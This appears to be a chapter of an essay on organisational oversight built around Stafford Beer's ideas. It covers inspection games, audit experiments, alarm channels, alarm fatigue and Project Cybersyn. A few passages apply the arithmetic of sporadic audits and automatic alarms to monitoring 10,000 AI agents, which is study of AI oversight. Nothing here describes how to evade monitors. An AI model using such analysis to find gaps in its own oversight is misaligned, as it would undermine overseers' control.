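Inspections that find little may still prevent a good deal, if people behave better because an inspector might come. The basic condition is that the chance of a penalty, q, multiplied by its size, F, must exceed the gain from misbehaving, g:

q × F > g

Suppose that a steelworks department saves £200 by skipping a hardness test on one shift, and the penalty is £2,000 from its budget. The department loses money on average by skipping if the chance of the penalty is above 10%. If an inspector comes on 40% of shifts and notices half of the skipped tests, and operational management acts on half of what he notices, the chance is exactly 10%. For the 10,000 agents, a bad action has a 0.06% chance of inspection, so the penalty would have to be about 1,700 times the gain, assuming that a penalty can deter an AI model at all.

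In practice, the inspector and the department adapt to each other. If the inspector always comes, the department always runs the test, and the visits look like a waste of money. If he then stops coming, the department stops testing. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Each side would exploit any fixed habit in the other, so in equilibrium both act at random. The inspector comes on 10% of shifts, the rate at which the department neither gains nor loses by skipping the test (if he always notices a skipped test and management always acts). The department skips just often enough to make the visits worth their cost, which is 5% of shifts if a visit costs £300 and catching a skipped test saves the works £6,000.

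A higher penalty doesn't reduce the skipping in this game. Doubling it to £4,000 halves the number of visits, but the department still skips 5% of tests, because that figure depends only on what a visit costs and what it saves. Operational management can do better by committing in advance to send inspectors on 12% of shifts. If it announces this and everyone believes it, the department never gains by skipping. The promise is hard to keep, because after a year in which the inspectors have found nothing, their visits will be an obvious thing to cut.

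The game also gives a more exact version of Beer's point about patrols and tunnels. From the department's point of view, the chance of an inspection has to be 10% on every shift. An inspector who came on every tenth shift would make as many inspections, but the department would know that it was safe on the other nine. Even an irregular schedule is partly predictable if the inspector never comes twice in one week, because everyone can relax for the rest of the week after a visit. Drawing lots before each shift, with the same odds every time, avoids this and requires no more inspections on average.

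Economists have studied a similar problem in lending. In a model that Robert Townsend published in 1979, a lender must pay to verify a borrower's report of how his business has done. If the lender must either always check a given claim or never check it, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender checks only when the borrower says he can't pay it. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png let the lender check at random and showed that this can be better, because a guaranteed check often deters more than it needs to. If the penalty for a false claim is large, the borrower may tell the truth even when the lender checks only one claim in three, which saves the cost of checking the other two. A plant's managers could apply the same idea by checking only some of the reports that benefit whoever wrote them.

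Deterrence doesn't fit well with Beer's aim for an audit, which was to learn how the work really gets done. A charge-hand who expects a fine for using his private notebook will leave it in his locker when the inspector comes. Operational management can reduce this problem by punishing false reports rather than the faults themselves. The charge-hand then has a reason to admit to the notebook, and operational management finds out that the official schedule doesn't work.

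### Raising the audit rate

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of raising the chance of a government audit from its usual level of about 4% to 100%. He worked in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national programme. A typical project cost a little under $9,000. In randomly selected subdistricts, the villages learned before construction began that the government's audit agency was certain to audit them and would present the results at an open village meeting.

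Olken used his own engineers, not the auditors' findings, to measure how much money went missing. The engineers dug ten small holes in each road to see how much material it contained, asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, and compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost when nobody is stealing.

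About 27.7% of spending on the road was missing in villages without the promised audit, compared with about 19.2% in villages with it. That is a drop of 8.5 percentage points, or roughly 30%. The estimate is fairly uncertain, and one version of the analysis gives a drop of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the drop was about nine points in every version.

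Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Some villages were audited during construction as well as afterwards, but Olken found no significant difference between these and the villages that were only expecting an audit. The early audits may still have mattered, since he included them to convince everyone that the threat was real. In terms of the inspection game, they showed that the agency would keep its promise.

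Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, probably because q remained well below one. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages kept their expenditure ledgers incorrectly, for example, and 38% had not followed the rules on procurement. Hardly any of the findings would have supported a prosecution. The size of the penalty probably mattered too, since the audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6% went missing in those villages.

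Some of the misconduct may have shifted to hiring, because the auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, family members of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road than in other villages, a large difference given that only 30% of households had such work. This may be because officials facing an audit wanted workers they could trust. Olken thinks favouritism is more likely, partly because well-connected villagers who weren't relatives saw no similar increase, but he does not consider the matter settled.

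The audits were worthwhile, since each one cost the programme about $335 and reduced the missing money by about $468. However, Olken compared only two audit rates, 4% and 100%. He suggests that 50% or even 25% might have achieved most of the benefit, because costs rise in proportion to the number of audits while the response may level off. The deterrence condition gives a reason to expect this levelling off, because once q is high enough that stealing doesn't pay for a particular official, more audits don't deter him further. But officials differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so there is probably no single rate at which they would all stop stealing.

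Olken also gave some villages anonymous comment forms, which people could return in a sealed box. On average the forms made little difference to how much money went missing. They reduced the losses where schoolchildren took them home, but not where neighbourhood heads handed them out. Comments on the forms the heads handed out were more favourable, even though more money was missing in those villages. Apparently the heads had given the forms to people who liked the project.

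### Auditors with a reason to look away

Olken's engineers filled in the same checklists as the government's auditors, and the two sets of scores agreed well enough to show that the auditors weren't simply selling good reports. The auditors had no obvious need to do so, since the villages didn't pay them. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

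*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these audits were close to worthless. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the samples. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while independent engineers who took readings at the same plants found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

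The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the rules for about half of them. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

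Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

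Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy mattered, since the pollution they reported under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat readings do little good if a plant can respond to an honest auditor by hiring a more lenient one the next year.

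The repeat readings were much closer to Beer's sporadic audit than the yearly audits were. They were unannounced, they covered only part of the work, and the people who took them answered to neither the plant nor its auditor. The yearly audits were not much like Beer's, because auditors scheduled them in advance under both sets of rules, and a plant could run its filters on the day. The repeat readings add to the case for occasional audits that skip levels to test the auditors below, since the chance of a repeat gives every auditor a reason to be accurate about every reading, including those that are never repeated.

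### After the auditors leave

Both experiments measured behaviour during audits or soon afterwards. The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from Brazil, where the federal government audited the use of federal money in randomly chosen municipalities. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020) counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Some municipalities were therefore audited more than once, so researchers can use a later audit to see whether a municipality behaves differently after an earlier one.

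Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is relative to the existing level of corruption, so the comparable figure for Olken's villages is 30%, not 8.5 percentage points. The studies measured different things in different countries, but it isn't surprising that a past audit has less effect than one that is certain to come.

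In an earlier working paper, Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in corruption to politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election. In the villages Olken studied, losing an election seems to have been the main threat. The contrast suggests that audits can deter through different penalties in different places, and that audits with no penalty might not deter.

Another problem in long-running programmes is that auditors may get to know the people they inspect. Olken warned that villages might learn to bribe auditors who kept coming back, and suggested rotating auditors frequently. Brazil's auditors stay for only two weeks. Ferrali and Kim note in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the short stay limits the risk of capture, and that previous studies found no evidence of auditors manipulating their reports.

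Ferrali and Kim's own results, on how the same audits affected bureaucrats, are less encouraging. The only short-run improvement they found was in managerial practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. This surprised them, because the audits do get corrupt politicians removed from office, and Brazilian law also allows severe penalties for corrupt bureaucrats. One possible explanation is that the bureaucrats did not expect to face those penalties. If so, the value of q that matters is the one each person believes applies to them, and an audit that frightens a mayor may do little to change how the people who handle the money behave.

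## How does the alarm channel work, and when does it fail?

An audit finds trouble only if an inspector happens to look in the right place. The ten inspectors in the earlier example would almost certainly miss the one action that empties the company's bank account. With an alarm, whoever or whatever is closest to the trouble sends a signal, so the centre doesn't have to guess where to look.

### A signal without an explanation

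Beer called this channel algedonic, from the Greek for pain and pleasure. In *Brain of the Firm*, he introduced the word with a simple machine. A roulette wheel feeds ten electrical contacts, of which five light a red lamp and five a green one. A man who likes red wants to see more of it, but he doesn't know how the machine works, and nothing in the machine can represent his preference. He has two switches, marked Reward and Punish. When red comes up, he presses Reward, which moves a strip inside the machine so that six of the ten contacts give red. When green comes up, he presses Punish, which moves the strip again so that seven do. Both switches do the same thing, because rewarding red and punishing green both call for more red, but the man doesn't need to know this.

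For Beer, two systems use algedonic communication when they share no language. A dog trainer, for example, can't explain to the dog what he wants and doesn't know what changes in its brain when he scolds it.

The machine's signals run downwards, from the person who has a preference to the thing that must change. The alarm channel runs upwards, but it also leaves out the explanation because the two ends don't share a vocabulary. A crane driver who thinks a ladle of molten steel is about to fall can't express this in terms of return on capital, and most of the board couldn't follow an account of what is wrong with the hook. But everyone on the board can understand that something is very bad. A signal that reports only severity is also quick to send, and it gives the managers in between very little to edit. Beer wanted the alarm to be hard to miss, so his plan for a company's control room included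 flashing red lights and bells.

Beer later proposed a meter on the same principle, with a knob that people could turn anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction. Each section of a factory would have one, and a large dial in the boss's office would show the sum. A crew fed up with late deliveries of raw material could turn its meter down without writing a report. Beer preferred this to opinion polls, in which people can only answer somebody else's question, even if they wish they had been asked a different one.

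The factory trial never took place. About fifteen people from his own project tried ten meters during a lecture, and they soon learned to rig them, agreeing to swing between approval and disapproval to confuse the lecturer. He could not tell a joke from a complaint because the signal came without reasons. Even when everyone uses the meters honestly, the total falls by only 2% if one crew in fifty turns its knob from full satisfaction to full disquiet. A sum may measure morale well, but it would hide the crane driver's alarm as thoroughly as a monthly average would.

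### The direct line to policy

People who describe the alarm channel often confuse two designs. Beckford defines the algedonic mechanism as a device that sends pain and pleasure signals to senior management, which suggests a direct line inside one organization. *Brain of the Firm* also describes a timed escalation, in which an unsolved problem passes from one recursion level to the next.

In a steelworks, the direct line might be a cord that lights a lamp in front of the people who set policy. The crane driver can pull it without asking anyone, and an instrument could trigger it too. Bypassing the managers in between is especially useful when one of them is the problem. Tetradian's *Pervasives and the VSM algedonic link*, a practitioner's post, gives the example of a ship in danger when only the most junior crew member has noticed. It also argues that alarms need to travel sideways and downwards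 as well as up. This seems right for the crane, since the people standing under the ladle need the warning before the board does.

No manager has to approve an alarm, but a manager can still disable the channel or retaliate against the person who used it, and the people at the top can ignore the alarm. Tetradian argues that workers on an assembly line should control the stop signal, because a manager's bonus may depend on the quantity produced.

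The people in policy learn from the lamp only that something is badly wrong. They first need to prevent any harm that can't be undone, for instance by having the area under the crane cleared. Then somebody has to find out what happened, and a sporadic audit suits this well because an inspector can go and look at the hook. The alarm is no reason for the people in policy to start running the melting shop, although those who rose through operations may be tempted to, as they were in the training exercise that Leonard watched.

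In Beer's breathing example, the woman who runs for the bus stops controlling her breath once she has caught it, because the reflex takes over again. An organization has no such reflex, and a cord that signals trouble doesn't signal when the trouble is over. When Policy intervenes, it should therefore set a condition for ending the intervention, such as a load test that the crane must pass. Otherwise, the shop's manager may still need permission to move a ladle a year later.

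### The alarm with a clock

Beer designed the timed escalation for Chile's nationalized industries, where a computer program was to watch each plant's figures for signs of change. If the ratio for a plant's annealing department moved out of its usual range, for example, the alert would go only to that department. Beer assumed that a unit in trouble would try to solve the problem itself and should have the chance. If it couldn't do that in a reasonable time, it would ask the level above for help.

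Beer then considered a manager who was too cocksure, too lazy or too corrupt to ask for help. His solution was to set a recovery time for each ratio in advance. If the ratio is still out of range when that time is up, the alert automatically becomes an alarm at the next recursion level, which has its own recovery time. Suppose the department has three days, the works a further week and the company two weeks after that. A fault that nobody fixes will reach the works on day 3, the company on day 10 and the corporation on day 24. Beer said it would be a disgrace if an alarm from a plant ever reached the minister, because every level in between would have failed.

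Timed escalation also keeps most problems from reaching the top. If the departments have 1,000 alerts in a month and each level solves 90% of those it receives, 100 reach the works, ten reach the company and one reaches the corporation. Ordinary reporting also filters out problems, but there managers choose what to pass on, whereas timed escalation drops a problem only if the figures return to normal.

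A dishonest manager can therefore falsify the figures, push the ratio back into range for an hour so that the clock restarts, or ask for a very long recovery time. Beer wanted workers' committees to help set these times because he feared that the system might otherwise become oppressive, and he thought people would readily accept automatic alarms if they controlled the settings. That seems fair to the workers, but it leaves room for abuse. Operational management could reduce the problem by having auditors compare the agreed times with actual repair times, and by resetting a clock only after the ratio has stayed in range for several days.

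The level that receives the alarm is obliged to help the unit, for example by sending a fitter from another department or changing the resource bargain. Beer let the unit's own management choose the remedy, and the level above was concerned only with whether the figures were back within their limits. That test also makes it clear when the help should end, which is an advantage over the cord. But timed escalation works only for things that somebody has already decided to measure, and three days is too long to wait when people are standing under a ladle, so a steelworks would need both designs.

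### Unusual success

The alarm channel also carries pleasure, although most discussions cover only pain. Suppose the annealing department's output rises well above its usual range and stays there. The crew may have found a better way to load the furnaces, which other departments would want to copy, or they may have stopped doing the hardness tests. The signal doesn't distinguish between these, but either would be worth a visit. A report of shortfalls alone would miss both.

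Tetradian considers signals of success as important as warnings, because they show that the organization is achieving what it set out to do. But they don't fit the timed design well, because nobody needs to recover from a success. The clock would have to measure how long the success lasts and trigger a signal once it no longer looks like luck. A manager may also want to hide a success, because operational management might raise her target for next year. If she expects that, she will probably spread the extra output over several months, and nobody else will learn about the better way to load a furnace.

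### What a bypass gains

Suppose that bad news from the furnace floor has to pass through four levels of management, and that each level passes it on with probability 0.9. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

About a third of the bad news is lost, even though every manager passes on nine items out of ten. For 95% of it to reach the top, each level would have to pass on 98.7%. A direct line that works nine times in ten gets much more of it through than the chain does, because the news has to pass through only one step. If the works keeps both, the news is lost only when both fail, about 3% of the time.

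This last figure holds only if the line and the chain fail independently, and often they won't. If the crew believes that nobody at the top acts on bad news, they won't tell their manager or pull the cord.

Beer did a similar calculation about advice, with a worse result. A chief executive asks three directors whether to approve a plan, and each director asks three division heads. The right answer is yes. Each division head is right with probability 0.7, each director judges the advice he gets correctly with probability 0.8, and the chief executive judges his correctly with probability 0.9. The directors and the chief executive are cautious, so they say yes only if all three of their subordinates do. A director then gives the right answer with probability 0.7³ × 0.8, or about 0.27. All three directors are right with probability of about 0.02, so the chief executive reaches the right decision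 less than 2% of the time.

Beer admitted that he had biased the example by fixing the right answer in advance. Most of the error comes from requiring unanimity. If a majority of the three were enough at each stage, the chief executive would be right about 62% of the time on the same assumptions. For an alarm, it makes sense to let any one person raise it. If three people can each see a fault and each would report it with probability 0.7, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. But any one person's mistake will also set off the alarm.

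### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose that the 10,000 AI agents of the earlier example take a million actions a day, of which ten are real emergencies. An automatic alarm catches 99% of emergencies and goes off wrongly on only 0.1% of harmless actions. On an average day it will produce

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. The alarm goes off for one harmless action in a thousand, but there are 100,000 harmless actions for every emergency. Making it more sensitive would hardly help, because there are only ten emergencies to catch, compared with about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

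The alarm is still very useful in theory. If the ten inspectors spent their 600 daily readings on these 1,010 alarms, they would find about six of the ten emergencies each day. If they read random actions instead, they would find about one every six months. A second, independent test of equal accuracy would cut the false alarms to about one a day, but two tests of the same action often make the same mistakes.

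The inspectors still have to read carefully after ninety-nine false alarms in a row. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Most people answered about the same share of alarms as they expected to be real. If 1% of alarms were real, an inspector who did the same would answer ten of the day's 1,010 alarms and reach a real emergency about one day in ten. This is an extrapolation, because the alarms in the experiment were more reliable than that, but some hospital alarms are almost as unreliable.

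### Alarms that people stop answering

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive-care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only on a screen, but about 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for serious heart-rhythm disturbances and judged 89% of them false. They blamed badly chosen settings, the patients' conditions and weaknesses in the software.

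That study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2017) measured both. About 550 hours of video contained 11,745 alarms, of which 50, fewer than one in 200, called for any action. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond. They were quicker when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm, and when the same patient had already had an alarm that needed treatment. Since so few alarms called for action, the nurses' slowness seems more like a sensible use of time than carelessness. The danger is that a real emergency can look like an ordinary alarm for the first ten minutes.

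The usual remedy is fewer alarms. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a hospital unit in Boston that widened its heart-rate limits, silenced a class of minor alarms that used to stop by themselves, and required a nurse to attend to the rest. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the staff reported no harm to patients. Other hospitals have tried short delays, so that a monitor sounds only if a reading stays abnormal. This is Beer's clock with a period of seconds. Paine and colleagues (2016) reviewed such attempts and found several promising, but there was little evidence on whether they were safe.

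Counting alarms is much easier than showing that a ward with fewer alarms misses no emergencies. Harm from a missed alarm is rare, so one unit could go months without any even if the new limits were somewhat too wide. Even if the unit missed none of a hundred real emergencies, its true miss rate could still be almost 3%, by the rule of three.

### Alarms that somebody turns off

People who live with false alarms may also switch the alarm off. On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed eleven people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal inquiry that July that the general alarm had been "inhibited" for about a year. The sensors still reported gas and fire to a computer on the bridge, but they no longer set off the rig's lights and sirens automatically. He said his superiors did not want false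 alarms to wake people at three in the morning. He also testified that a gas safety system in the driller's cabin had been bypassed, and that a supervisor had told him the whole fleet ran that way.

Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed that this was a lapse. It said that the crew on the bridge was supposed to assess a warning before sounding the general alarm by hand, in line with accepted practice at sea. It also said that the hundreds of individual detectors were all working. Assessing warnings first is a reasonable way to deal with false alarms if the crew has time to think. On the night of the accident they had a few minutes and a great many warnings at once, and they sounded the general alarm only after gas had exploded. The delay may not have made much difference to the eleven who died, several of whom were already trying to control the well.

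In Beer's terms, the rig had replaced a direct line with a one-step relay. Whoever made that decision slept undisturbed every night, but it endangered everyone aboard in an emergency. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to the people whom the alarm annoys. The industrial standard ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation first published in 2009, calls for plants to control who may suppress an alarm, keep a record of each suppression, and limit how long an alarm can be temporarily silenced before it comes back automatically.

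These rules are sound, but it is hard to tell how many accidents they have prevented. Plants that adopt them usually report how far the number of alarms has fallen, which is little evidence that the important ones still work. A sporadic audit can test that directly, because an inspector can release a little test gas next to a sensor and listen for the siren. If the general alarm really had been inhibited for a year, one unannounced test at any time that year would have revealed it.

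### Alarms that nobody raises

An alarm that depends on a person can also fail because the person keeps quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Others expected speaking up to damage a relationship, bring punishment or make no difference. The sample is too small to show how common such silence is.

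*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) found that many employees also follow unspoken rules about when it is safe to speak, such as not going over the boss's head and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The alarm channel contradicts both rules. It bypasses the boss by design and requires no explanation, so a crane driver may pull the cord with only a bad feeling about the hook.

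Whether he pulls the cord will depend on what happens to people who pull it when nothing is wrong. Suppose that stopping the crane costs the works £5,000 and that a falling ladle would cost £1 million, leaving aside any deaths. Stopping the crane is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fall is above £5,000 / £1,000,000, or 0.5%. If he pulls the cord at that threshold, he will be wrong 199 times out of 200. A manager who reprimands people for false alarms will therefore teach him to wait until he is nearly certain, by which time the ladle may already be falling.

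Training people to speak up does not seem to be enough. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a randomized experiment in which some anaesthetists took a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation where colleagues did questionable things. Those who took the workshop challenged their colleagues no more than the others did.

The evidence on hotlines is more encouraging. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch found that American companies with more reports to their internal hotlines went on to have fewer lawsuits and pay less in fines and settlements. This suggests that frequent reports are often a better sign than none, but it is only a correlation, and well-run companies may get more reports because their employees trust them.

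Anonymity protects the person who reports, but it also makes it easier to play tricks like the ones Beer's colleagues played on their lecturer. Anonymity doesn't help if the wrong people control who can use the channel, as when neighbourhood heads handed out the comment forms in Olken's villages.

Tetradian proposes treating any misuse of the channel as an incident to learn from, including a failure to use it when someone should have. But an alarm nobody raised leaves no record. Timed escalation can catch some of these cases because it doesn't depend on anyone raising the alarm. For the rest, an engineer on a sporadic audit could ask the crane drivers when they last considered pulling the cord but didn't, and why.

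## What happened when the design was built, and has the model been tested?

Beer got the chance to build his design at full scale in Chile. Salvador Allende's socialist government, which took office in 1970, was nationalizing some three hundred firms. Many of their managers had left, sometimes taking the order books with them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a senior official at the state development corporation, wrote to Beer for help. By November they had a plan, Project Cybersyn (short for "cybernetic synergy"), and work on it continued until the coup of 11 September 1973. The plan included an automatic alarm that followed the model closely, but it made much less provision for sporadic audits.

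### From the plant to the whole economy

Beer treated the nationalized economy as a set of nested viable systems. A plant belonged to an enterprise, the enterprise to a sector such as textiles, the sector to a branch such as consumer industry, and the branch to total industry, under the Minister of Economics. Beer's first plan had no branches. He thought they were probably added for political reasons, but he approved, because total industry had seemed to contain too many sectors for one level to manage. The nesting also continued down to the individual worker and up to the nation. At the national level, Beer put the president in charge of policy, but Allende thought that role belonged to the people. *Stafford Beer and the legacy of Cybersyn* (Leonard, 2015) reports that Hermann Schwember, one of the project's leaders, counted eleven levels.

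Teams of engineers visited the plants and drew a flow chart of each plant's work, with thicker lines for larger flows. They then agreed with the people running the plant, usually a workers' committee, on what to measure. Ten or a dozen indicators seemed to be enough. They covered stocks of raw materials and finished goods, any process that might hold up the rest, and absenteeism, which Beer used as a rough measure of discontent. Under the plan, a plant could also add its own indicators for the computer to monitor, without telling anyone what they measured.

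The higher levels were harder to measure because nothing is produced outside the plants. The team had to derive each sector's figures from those of its plants, and a simple total or average could hide a failing plant. Beer admitted that their solution was rough and ready.

### Actuality, capability and potentiality

The computer needed three numbers for each indicator. Actuality is what the plant is doing now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if people really worked at it. Potentiality is what it ought to be doing after somebody has developed its resources and removed the constraints, within what is known to be feasible.

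Suppose that a cement kiln produces 60 tonnes a day. It could produce 80 if the crew ran it well, and 100 with a better burner and a reliable supply of fuel. Beer defined three ratios:

productivity = actuality / capability = 60 / 80 = 0.75

latency = capability / potentiality = 80 / 100 = 0.8

performance = actuality / potentiality = 60 / 100 = 0.6

Performance also equals productivity times latency, because capability cancels out (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). The ratios have no units, so one program could handle a kiln and a fish cannery in the same way.

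Low productivity suggests a problem in how people are running the kiln, while low latency suggests that it needs investment. Beer also wanted latency to reveal damage that cost accounts miss. If the manager skips maintenance, the kiln's capability might drop to 66 tonnes while it still produces 60. Her costs fall and her productivity rises to 0.91, so her performance looks better, but latency has fallen from 0.8 to 0.66.

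In Cybersyn, however, only actuality arrived every day. The engineers and the plant agreed on capability and potentiality in advance, and the computer stored both. The ratio would therefore reveal the neglected kiln only after somebody had inspected it and corrected the stored figure. A manager who persuaded the engineers to accept a low capability would also get an inflated productivity figure, though her performance would stay the same.

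### Telling a real change from a bad day

Most daily fluctuations in these ratios are meaningless. Consultants in London wrote a program called Cyberstride, for use at Chile's national computing centre, to pick out the meaningful ones. It first tested whether a new figure was plausible given the plant's earlier ones, then calculated the three ratios and looked for signs of change.

The team had already chosen a mathematical method when Alan Dunsmuir, one of the consultants, rang Beer late at night about a forecasting paper that Harrison and Stevens had published in December 1971. Beer stayed up reading it, and the next day the team replaced their method with the paper's.

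The program uses Harrison and Stevens's method to assign a probability to each of four explanations for the latest figure: nothing has changed, the figure is a one-off, the level has shifted and will stay at its new value, or a new trend has begun. It revises these probabilities as more figures arrive.

A simplified example with two explanations shows how this works. Suppose that the kiln's productivity has stayed near 0.75 for weeks, and on Monday it is 0.65. From experience, three such drops in four are one-offs, such as a typing error or a power cut, so the chance of a lasting fall is 25%. On Tuesday the figure is 0.66. If Monday's drop was a one-off, a second low figure would be a coincidence, with a chance of perhaps 5%. If the fall is lasting, the chance of another low figure is more like 95%. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a lasting fall is now

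(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 86%

A third low figure on Wednesday would raise it above 99%. A cruder alarm that goes off whenever a figure falls outside a fixed range would have gone off on Monday, and three times out of four it would have been wrong. Waiting for more evidence avoids most of those false alarms but delays real ones by a day or two. The method also becomes more sensitive once a change looks possible, so it can quickly determine whether the change is real.

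An alert went to the plant or enterprise concerned. Under Beer's timed escalation, it would go to the next level up only if the problem lasted longer than an agreed recovery time.

### How much of it ran

The most successful part of the project was Cybernet, a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over communication lines. Within four months, it linked factories along the length of Chile to Santiago.

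Cyberstride took longer. A temporary version was running in March 1972, but in May the team needed a week to tune it to eight series of figures. By July it was routinely processing thirty indicators, about as many as three plants would produce. The permanent version, which the team had adapted to generate alarms, printed its first results in November 1972, more than two months late and ten months before the coup. Beer explains in detail how an alarm would move up from one level to the next, but gives no example of this happening.

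Accounts differ on how many firms took part. Beer writes in one place that the system included roughly 60% of the enterprises in the nationalized economy in October 1972, and in another that about 400 enterprises, representing about 70% of that economy, were using it by then. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006), a history of the project, reports that by May 1973 about 27% of the nationalized enterprises, together earning about half of the sector's revenue, belonged to the system to some degree. A more recent estimate is that the team had modelled and connected only about twenty factories.

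These figures probably count different things. A firm with a telex machine could send messages without a flow chart, and a firm with a flow chart could send figures that Cyberstride wasn't yet ready to analyse. With ten indicators each, 400 enterprises would have needed 4,000 tuned series, and tuning them at the pace of May 1972 would have taken almost ten years. The team later wrote programs to speed up the tuning, but Beer acknowledged that many series were still not properly calibrated in October. Far fewer firms probably had a working alarm than his percentages suggest.

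The figures also arrived late. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, recalls that data and reports took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time". This was much faster than in advanced countries, which by Beer's estimate waited nine months for a full picture of their economies. But if the figures take three days to arrive and the program needs two or three of them to confirm a breakdown, the kiln's manager will usually know about it long before the alert reaches him. The alert would be more useful to the level above him, especially if he had not reported the breakdown.

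### The room and the meters

The operations room was a hexagon ten metres across. People sat in armchairs with buttons in the arms and called up any of 1,200 slides onto the screens. Beer wanted workers' committees to use the room, so he asked for large knobs that they could thump. One screen showed alarms from the enterprises below, with flashing red lights, but there was no money for the electronics, so somebody had to change the display by hand. Beer had designed the alarms to rise without any manager's help, but they would have depended on a member of staff to display them.

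The room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973. Beer wrote that "of course it was not 'running the Chilean economy'", because the links to the rest of the system were still missing. Three days before the coup, Allende ordered the project team to move the room into the presidential palace, but according to Americas Quarterly the move never happened. Critics have complained that the room displayed a lot of information but gave people few ways to send decisions out. Espejo partly accepts this criticism and blames the speed of the project's last months, though he thinks the idea behind the room was sound.

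Beer left one wall blank for a meter of public feeling. Groups watching a government broadcast would turn knobs to show how satisfied they were, and everyone in the studio and at home would see the total. In the version Leonard describes, an interviewer could ask people how things were going and also record their age and sex. That would make the results easier to analyse, but it would bring back the set questions that Beer disliked in opinion polls. The public meters never got beyond the small trial in which his colleagues learned to fool the lecturer.

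The project's leaders also failed to act on a warning about the project itself. On 7 January 1973 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, ran a story under the headline "Chile run by computer". Beer urged the government to present Cybersyn to the press at once, before its opponents could define it. Ministers made and reversed decisions for a week, then did nothing. Beer called ignoring this warning the cardinal error, and said one reason for it was that the team had no way to handle alarms about anything except production. "We had not got that far", he wrote. A timed alarm would not have helped, since nobody was measuring the project's reputation.

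### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 lorry owners and shopkeepers went on strike to bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency headquarters next to the telex room, with eight sections covering matters such as transport and food, and similar centres in the regions. The centres were soon handling 2,000 messages a day. Two members of Beer's team separated the messages that needed an instant decision from those that only added to the general picture. According to Americas Quarterly, 50,000 trucks blockaded the streets of Santiago, and the government used the telex to guide 200 trucks with loyal drivers into the city on roads that were still open.

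Beer reports that a senior minister said the government would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without its cybernetic tools. But *Project Cybersyn*, a set of notes that draws on Medina's history, argues that the government seems not to have used Cyberstride, the control room or any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked just as well.

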